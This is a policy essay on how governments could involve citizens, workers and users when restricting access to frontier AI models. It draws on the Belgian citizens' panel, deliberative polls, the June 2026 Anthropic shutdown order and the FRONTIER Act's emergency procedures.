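The members presented their report on 25 May 2024. In a video message, the prime minister told them, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. He also invited them to discuss it at his office. A vice-president of the European Commission congratulated them in another message. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, came closest to responding to the report's content, saying that the AI Act already included some of their ideas but that others, such as those on education, were new.

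No later written reply from the Belgian government appears to be public. So a panel member who wanted to know whether the government agreed with the panel about deepfakes learned less than a commenter on California's privacy rules, who got a written answer. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, reports that members and others at the presentation were already asking where the work would go next and how it would have influence. Few journalists attended, so officials risked little public criticism if they did not act on the report.

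The panel also came too late to affect the AI Act. EU negotiators had agreed its main terms on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel's first weekend. The Commission can now restrict access to a model, as the members wanted, but lawmakers had settled that before the panel met. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which EU leaders adopted on 27 June 2024, a month after the presentation.

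A duty to reply would also have helped with accuracy. In its press release *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU stated that the AI Act does not mention AI's environmental impact. This overlooks the act's requirement to document the energy used in developing a model. An official who had to answer the panel point by point would probably have noticed the error, and could then have discussed whether that requirement was enough. In a paper on citizen participation, Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests planning for reasoned replies and a follow-up committee of citizens from the start.

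### Who sets the question and chooses the experts

Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it served to build public support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped. They call this "citizenwashing" and think it was a deeper problem than the missing reply.

The organisers set three questions: how AI would evolve in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what European governments and companies should focus on. None of them asked whether Europe should develop AI further. The panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart noted that trade unions and critical groups working on data rights were absent. After the early sessions, the organisers thought members had become too negative about AI, so they changed the experts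 for the last weekend to "re-balance" members' views.

This last point is the most damaging. Organisers may reasonably bring in an expert to correct a mistake or fill a gap, but here they were responding to the members' opinions. The members' average scores show that those opinions did become more favourable over the three weekends.

| Statement or question, scored out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
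| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| People drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The fall in concern about jobs is odd, because the same members wrote in their report that AI might increase unemployment and that it threatened many professions. The organisers had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of the experts the organisers chose.

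Petit and Oleart overstate their case when they describe the panel's economic ideas as mostly about attracting private investment and keeping taxes low. The members also called monopolies unsustainable and suggested a robot tax, a tax on AI profits and a universal basic income. The organisers seem to have narrowed the discussion without controlling the members' conclusions.

A sponsor with a stake in the outcome would be a bigger problem if the panel's question were about access to frontier AI. If the Commerce Department asked a panel how to choose trusted partners, the members might never consider whether the public should have to wait for access at all. The department could let unions, developers and civil-society groups jointly approve the question and the list of experts, though they might take weeks to agree.

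### Deliberative polls in 2025

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polls, which give outsiders more to check. Researchers ask a representative sample of people the same questions before and after they read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups. Participants do not have to agree on a text, so minority views stay visible in the results.

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six companies as partners, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. During the discussions they became open to these riskier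 uses if there were safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before it completes an action. The lab gave no percentages for this shift, so its size is unclear.

The responses came from companies because no government had commissioned the poll. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of work the company was already doing, and a Meta executive welcomed the feedback. Neither announced a change to a product. Two members of Congress attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the lab co-hosted that December. The Hoover Institution, another host, does not mention either of them promising to act on a poll, though.

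A month before the poll on agents, the lab ran another on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports samples of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With control groups, the lab could tell whether opinion would have changed without the discussions, which the Belgian organisers could not. But the Colorado groups are so small that, if about half of each group supported a proposal after the discussions, a gap of up to 18 percentage points between participants and controls could easily be due to chance. For the national groups, the figure is about 9 points.

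Universities have also organised panels like Belgium's. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who wrote 20 proposals. The organisers also drew on a survey of 734 residents, according to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Such a survey lets officials see whether a panel's concerns are common among people who did not take part.

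### Would anyone else accept the result?

The main political argument for a panel is that people who were not on it may accept a decision more readily, even one that goes against them, if they learn that people like themselves studied it. Under an access rule, for example, a small business owner might tolerate two more weeks without a model because a panel had agreed that hospitals should have it first.

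The AI polls do not test this, because they measure what participants think of AI after discussing it. One experiment with a control group, which Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarises, found that participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making once they knew more about concrete cases. But a person can come to like AI without becoming more willing to accept a government's decision about it. The Belgian scores give some reason for doubt, because the members' trust in the European institutions fell slightly and their trust in their federal government rose by only 0.1. If six days of discussion and meetings with ministers barely changed the members' trust in government, a news report about the panel may not raise other people's trust much either.

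To test acceptance directly, researchers would have to describe the same access decision to randomly chosen groups of outsiders, telling some that officials had decided alone and others that a citizens' panel had advised them. They would also have to vary whether the decision gave readers access to the model or took it away. The answers of those who lost access would matter most, since people rarely need persuading to accept a decision they like. Without such a test on AI policy, officials should not count on a panel to make a restriction more acceptable.

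Relying on a citizens' panel can also be opposed on principle. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that it requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many", she writes. This is a strong argument against letting a panel make the final decision, but a weaker one against a panel that only advises, as long as outsiders can read its reasons and disagree.

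### Could a standing panel decide in days?

Belgium took 20 days from sending the letters to drawing the 60 names, while the entire June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The members approved their final text 103 days after the letters went out. The whole project ran from 1 December 2023 to 30 June 2024, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* by Missions Publiques, one of the consultancies that ran the panel.

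A standing panel would avoid most of this delay because its members would already know the subject and each other. In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community decided to set up a permanent citizens' council. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that standing assemblies could involve people in decisions about AI faster than elections can.

Citizens' assemblies would be too slow for the first hours of an emergency. In June, 60 people drawn by lot could not have judged in time whether the jailbreak was dangerous, when even the specialists disagreed. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) asks which tasks assemblies are particularly well suited to. Assemblies are better at judging how much risk a society should accept than at diagnosing a technical fault.

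In the following two weeks, officials faced several decisions of the first kind, including who should get Mythos 5 back first and how long the public should go without Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on a fix. A trained panel could have discussed both questions online over a weekend, using a summary that left out the details of the jailbreak. It would have been even more useful if it had considered such questions months earlier, because officials would already have known, for example, whether people wanted hospitals to get access before banks.

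A standing panel would have its own problems. Nurses on night shifts and parents of small children would find it hardest to join a session called at two days' notice, so urgent meetings would be the least representative. Lobbyists would get to know members who served for years, and those members would become less like the people they were chosen to resemble. Replacing a third of the members every six months would help, but the organisers would have to keep training new people.

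Some advocates want a panel to consider a larger and less urgent question, the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, which requires inspections and a witness that all sides believe. The assembly would have months to deliberate, so speed matters less than in an emergency. Its independence from governments would also address part of the Belgian problem, though someone would still have to pay for the assembly, write its question and choose its experts.

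## What the cases share and the process they suggest for access rules

People outside government had the least say in the two decisions that most directly determined who could use a frontier model, and more say in decisions about workplace software, a treaty and a broad vision of AI.

| Case | Notice | Comment | Reasons | Review | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | About 90 minutes, to Anthropic alone | None | Partial, after the event | Usual APA claims barred | None |
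| Federal review framework | Text unpublished | Developers only | None published | Difficult without the text | AI developers |
| Commerce rules on weights and chips | Published | Before a decision on two, afterwards on two | Few replies to comments | Usual APA claims barred for export rules | None |
| US and Canadian strategies | Public invitation, no draft | About a month | No duty to reply | Nothing binding to review | Advisory task force in Canada |
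| California privacy rules | Published drafts | Two formal rounds | Reply to every relevant objection | State office checked legality | No board seats for workers |
| EU code of practice | Three published drafts | Three rounds, none on the final text | Partial | Commission judges the code as a whole | Nearly 1,000 participants, extra access for developers |
| US AI advisory bodies | Open meetings if FACA applies | Mainly through members | No duty to answer advice | Courts disagree about the balance rule | From no labour seats to three of 14 |
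| ILO convention | Published drafts | Written replies to drafts | Thin for articles settled in private | Each state decides whether to ratify | Workers hold a quarter of the votes |
| Belgian citizens' panel | Invitations by lot | Members only | No published reply | None | 60 people, advice only |

### Why the procedures differ

Urgency and the need for secrecy explain only some of these differences. Urgency can account for the first days of the June order, but officials finished the review framework by August and have had months since to publish it. Officials had good reason to protect the details of a jailbreak or the name of a suspected smuggler, but that does not justify hiding how a hospital can apply for early access.

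Legal exemptions predict the outcome better. California's agency answered every relevant objection because state law required it to, while the White House and Canada's innovation ministry had no legal duty to reply. When legislators write an exemption, they judge in advance how much urgency and secrecy a whole class of decisions will need. Congress presumably had chips and weapons parts in mind when it exempted export controls from the APA, but eight years later the exemption covered a decision about whether a Canadian lawyer could use a chatbot.

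Outsiders had the most bargaining power when they could withhold something the process needed. Worker delegates at the ILO had votes on a binding text, so employers had to negotiate with them. AI developers in Europe had no formal vote, but the code needed their signatures. Comments and advisory seats rarely gave outsiders as much leverage.

We cannot cleanly separate these causes with nine cases, because the decisions closest to national security also tended to be the most urgent, secret and exempt. But the cases suggest that officials seldom give reasons or replies voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require a fair process for access rules.

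### Nine questions from five senators

On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) asked the administration how it restricts access to AI models. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Its nine questions covered:

1. the public process and standards for deciding that a model is risky enough to restrict
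2. the legal authority for restrictions, including on foreign nationals inside the United States
3. the agencies and officials responsible
4. whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking
5. how affected companies can respond to a restriction and appeal
6. the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions
7. the authority for changes that officials ask developers to make, formally or informally, and the records they keep
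8. how officials will avoid disrupting access for customers, allies and critical infrastructure
9. whether the recent restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models

The fifth question, the most detailed on procedure, covers notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, protection of confidential business information, deadlines for decisions, standards for emergency action, ways to fix the problem, and reconsideration or appeal. A developer with all of these could contest an order effectively. A hospital would gain much less, because the question concerns "affected companies" and most of the list suits a company that built the model. The eighth question mentions customers as people whom officials should avoid disrupting, but doesn't address whether they will get a hearing.

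The sixth question is how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability and from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. It would have mattered most in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about this and there was no published standard for judging their claims.

The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions will lead customers to choose Chinese models. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order. That is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons and investors are not customers. But a business that loses its main tool on a Friday evening may want a backup, even if it doesn't prefer a Chinese model.

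### Amodei's proposal and other drafts

Two days before Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests. He proposed that a qualified third party test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter the release of any model the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous. Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four risks and to add "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

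Anthropic (2026) set out several such measures in an accompanying framework, as options that legislators could combine:

- The agency would have to ask a court for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could act first, but its measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. Its own assessment of the risk would not be enough.
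- Officials would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a quick review in court.

An equal-treatment rule would have forced officials to address Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same work as the jailbroken Fable, either by restricting both models or by explaining why they treated them differently. Letting officials act only on listed violations is harder to defend. If a government laboratory found a serious jailbreak after a model had passed its evaluation, officials might have to wait for an outside evaluator or the developer to confirm the risk. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting a power that officials might use against it.

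OpenAI published a competing blueprint on 2 June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that the blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a model. A developer could also release its model if the evaluator missed the deadline. That rule would protect companies from slow officials, but a short-staffed agency could fail to evaluate the models that most needed its attention in time.

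To address favouritism, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed in a May letter to the President that government reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Applied strictly, this rule might exclude the NSA from reviewing Anthropic's models, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Officials would then need another agency with equally good cyber testers. The letter also proposed a public catalogue of test methods and findings, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

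### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed procedure is in a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they released a broader draft and asked experts and the public for feedback, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups. The narrower bill followed in July.

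The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to follow the notice-and-comment process in section 553 of the APA for all regulations it makes under the act. The exceptions in that section would still apply, so officials could skip the comment period for good cause. The bill would also limit how much commenters could influence some of the definitions. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's framework starts at 10^25 and warns that dangerous models may need less computing power over time.

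Section 8 of the bill deals with emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which means, broadly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The process would have three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
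2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
3. If the danger remains, the Secretary may issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

This would be a large improvement for developers over the June letter. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would cover actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a phone call. But a developer that agreed to a request would be unlikely to challenge it, and officials could say they were acting on another ground, such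 as ordinary espionage.

Outsiders would gain much less. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and withdrawals, but not provisional orders. The public might see no official document about an 18-day order until the day it ended. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Section 8 allows the Secretary to restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", which officials could use to create a list of trusted partners. Yet it gives hospitals, unions and other users no hearing or opportunity to comment, even before a renewal.

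The bill remains in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors have since released a revised outline, so these provisions may change. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

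### A two-track process

A government could, for example, combine the better parts of these proposals in two tracks, one for general criteria and one for emergencies. No legislator has proposed this exact combination, and officials would need to test its deadlines.

Officials would put general criteria through notice and comment, accepting comments for 60 days and publishing replies to the main ones. The criteria would cover which findings justify a restriction and how officials compare a model with others already on sale. They would also cover how to become a trusted partner, how quickly officials must answer an application, and how long partners may have a model before everyone else. The test results and exact thresholds could stay classified. Congress would have to apply section 553 to these criteria, as the FRONTIER Act does for its regulations, because otherwise Commerce could rely on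 the exemption for export controls.

An emergency order would take effect at once and expire after 30 days. Officials would have to give the developer written reasons, hold a prompt hearing, publish a summary and consider public comments before any renewal. A request that limited who could use a model would count as an order, even if the developer agreed to it, so that officials could not avoid this process by making requests instead of issuing orders.

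Suppose a security firm reports that a popular model will write working attack code if the user describes the task as a repair. Government testers reproduce the result within hours and issue an order that evening. The table compares what would follow with the events of June 2026, counting the day of the order as day 0.

| Day | Illustrative process | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order takes effect, and the developer gets specific written reasons | Letter gave no specific details of the concern |
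| 1 | A cleared advocate for users receives the evidence | No equivalent |
| 2 | Trusted partners on the standing list regain access if their use is safe | Both models offline for everyone |
| 3 | Officials publish a summary and open comments | No official summary, though Bloomberg published the order on day 4 |
| 7 | Hearing before an official who did not issue the order | Private negotiations |
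| 9 | Written decision to keep, narrow or lift the order | No published decision |
| 14 | Comments still open | Some partners regained Mythos 5 |
| 17 | Comments close | Private negotiations |
| 18 | Testers confirm a fix, and officials lift the order with published conditions | Order lifted by letter, with the specific terms undisclosed |
| 30 | Order would have expired without a renewal | Order already lifted |

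In the invented case, the developer asks at the hearing to restore access for every use except programming. If the developer can reliably block requests for code, a translator or a lawyer could use the model again by day 9, but programmers would have to wait for the repair. The official would also ask whether competing models produce the same attack code, because the restriction may achieve little if they do.

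Under this process, trusted partners might have regained access 12 days earlier during the June shutdown, and a customer like Legion could have sent evidence to officials instead of going straight to court. The process might not have restored access for everyone sooner, because Anthropic still had to train a new filter and officials still had to check it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that requested a hearing on the last permitted day might wait until day 40 for a decision.

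If the repair failed, officials would have to answer the main comments before renewing the order. Two weeks is a short time to comment, especially for a small organisation, but a longer period would leave officials too little time to answer before day 30. They could instead keep accepting comments during a renewed order and answer the later ones before renewing it again.

### Where workers and the public come in

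Labour and public members would be most useful before an emergency, when officials are writing the criteria. An advisory panel could have three members each from unions, public-interest groups, infrastructure operators and developers. Congressional leaders could appoint the union and public-interest members, as California's legislature does for CalCompute. The panel would vote on recommendations, and officials would have to publish their reasons for rejecting any of them.

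During an emergency, the panel would meet between days 3 and 7 to advise on who should regain access first. A hospital technicians' union might know, for example, that small hospitals rely on a contractor missing from the list of partners. Officials could also draw on the findings of an earlier citizens' panel. Neither panel would have a veto, because a veto could let one absent or stubborn group keep a dangerous model online.

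The panel could do most of this work without classified evidence, but someone who speaks for users should see what officials are relying on. A precedent is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret surveillance requests and usually hears only from the government. A 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for security clearance. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. The advisers can see relevant classified material and argue, for example, for privacy and civil liberties.

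An advocate for AI users could work similarly. She would have clearance well before any emergency and receive the file on day 1. At the hearing she might ask whether officials had tested other models, or whether a narrower order would work. She couldn't discuss the evidence with a hospital or a union, but she could collect their questions before opening the file and keep receiving their comments afterwards.

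The precedent has limits. The surveillance court's advisers assist independent judges, whereas this advocate would appear before the department whose order she was questioning. If the Secretary chose her, he could choose someone unlikely to object, but Congress could give the appointment to a court instead. The advisers also cannot appeal on their own, so an advocate for AI users would need an explicit right to ask a judge for review.

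### Bagley's case against more procedure

In administrative law, Bagley (2019) argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that lawyers greatly exaggerate how far procedural rules make government legitimate or prevent powerful interests from capturing agencies. He writes that procedure can help with both, but less directly than people assume, and that it may also reduce legitimacy and worsen capture. He wants people to judge government by "how well it advances our collective goals", which Scharpf would call output legitimacy. According to the Niskanen Center, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have since adopted Bagley's argument.

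Bagley also argues that procedure is not neutral, because stricter court review of a new regulation tends to help whoever has the most to lose from government action. For example, he expected a Republican bill that would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for important rules to favour industry over environmentalists and consumers. He adds that removing legal procedures would not leave officials unchecked, because Congress and the President could still restrain them and agencies would keep their own internal rules.

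His objection applies with some force to the emergency track. A large developer would bring lawyers and technical experts to the hearing, and each missed deadline might become a ground for a lawsuit. The expiry date also favours release, because if officials failed to finish a renewal in time, a dangerous model could come back online without anyone having decided it was safe.

The design avoids part of the problem because officials issue the order first and carry out most of the procedure afterward, so a developer could not keep a dangerous model online just by demanding a hearing. Congress could also adopt an idea from Bagley, who thinks courts are too quick to strike down government action over a procedural defect. If officials missed the deadline for publishing a summary, a judge could order them to publish it immediately and leave the restriction in place. The risk at expiry would remain,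 though officials could reduce it by starting on a renewal as soon as a repair fell behind schedule.

Bagley's doubts about legitimacy are harder to answer. Nobody has shown that people who lose access to a model would accept the decision more readily after reading a summary. The June order drew wide criticism after almost no public procedure, but some critics objected because they thought the government had misjudged the danger, and a hearing might not have changed their minds. The case for the two tracks should therefore rest more on catching mistakes. Officials who negotiate privately with one company may not learn what users know about the effects of a shutdown or what rival developers know about their own models' capabilities.

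Checks by Congress and the President also provide less protection here than Bagley's general argument suggests. The President's own appointees issued the June order, and in August five senators still had to ask who makes such decisions and under what standards. Congress can restrain officials more effectively when it knows what they have done.

### Delay, leaks and capture

Delay is a more serious problem for the general criteria than for emergencies. Drafting a rule, taking comments for 60 days and answering them could easily take six months, and developers may release several new models in that time. Criteria that describe what a model can do would last longer than criteria that name products or set a computation threshold. Officials could also publish interim criteria and replace them after considering the comments. However, the Congressional Research Service noted that Executive Order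 14409 relies on existing funding, and a government that added hearings and replies without hiring more staff would soon miss its own deadlines.

Leaks are another risk, but limiting the full evidence to one or two cleared advocates keeps it small. The public summary needs more care, because a technique that attackers cannot use against an offline model might still work on another company's model. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results behind the June order. Officials should therefore warn other developers first and leave the technique out of the summary until those developers have checked their models. In some cases even a vague description would reveal too much, and officials would have to postpone the summary past day 3. A judge should approve that delay, since officials could otherwise make it routine.

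The large developers would probably influence the criteria more than anyone else. Studies of US rules and California's experience both suggest that businesses get more of what they want from comment periods. AI developers also know more about frontier models than their regulators do. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. A large developer could support evaluations that it can afford but a start-up cannot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of this kind of self-interest.

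Open consultation probably protects revisions from capture less reliably than Khan claims, because developers can dominate a consultation too. But they already had private access to officials when the government wrote its 2026 framework, and everyone else had none. Publishing drafts would at least let a start-up see a requirement that might exclude it, and seats on the panel would give hospitals and unions some of the access that developers already have. Officials could also publish a log of their meetings with companies and pay for small groups to hire technical help.

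Even with all of this, a union would know less than OpenAI about what OpenAI's next model can do. Unless the government builds its own ability to test frontier models, it and everyone who comments on its rules will continue to depend on the companies it regulates for much of the evidence.
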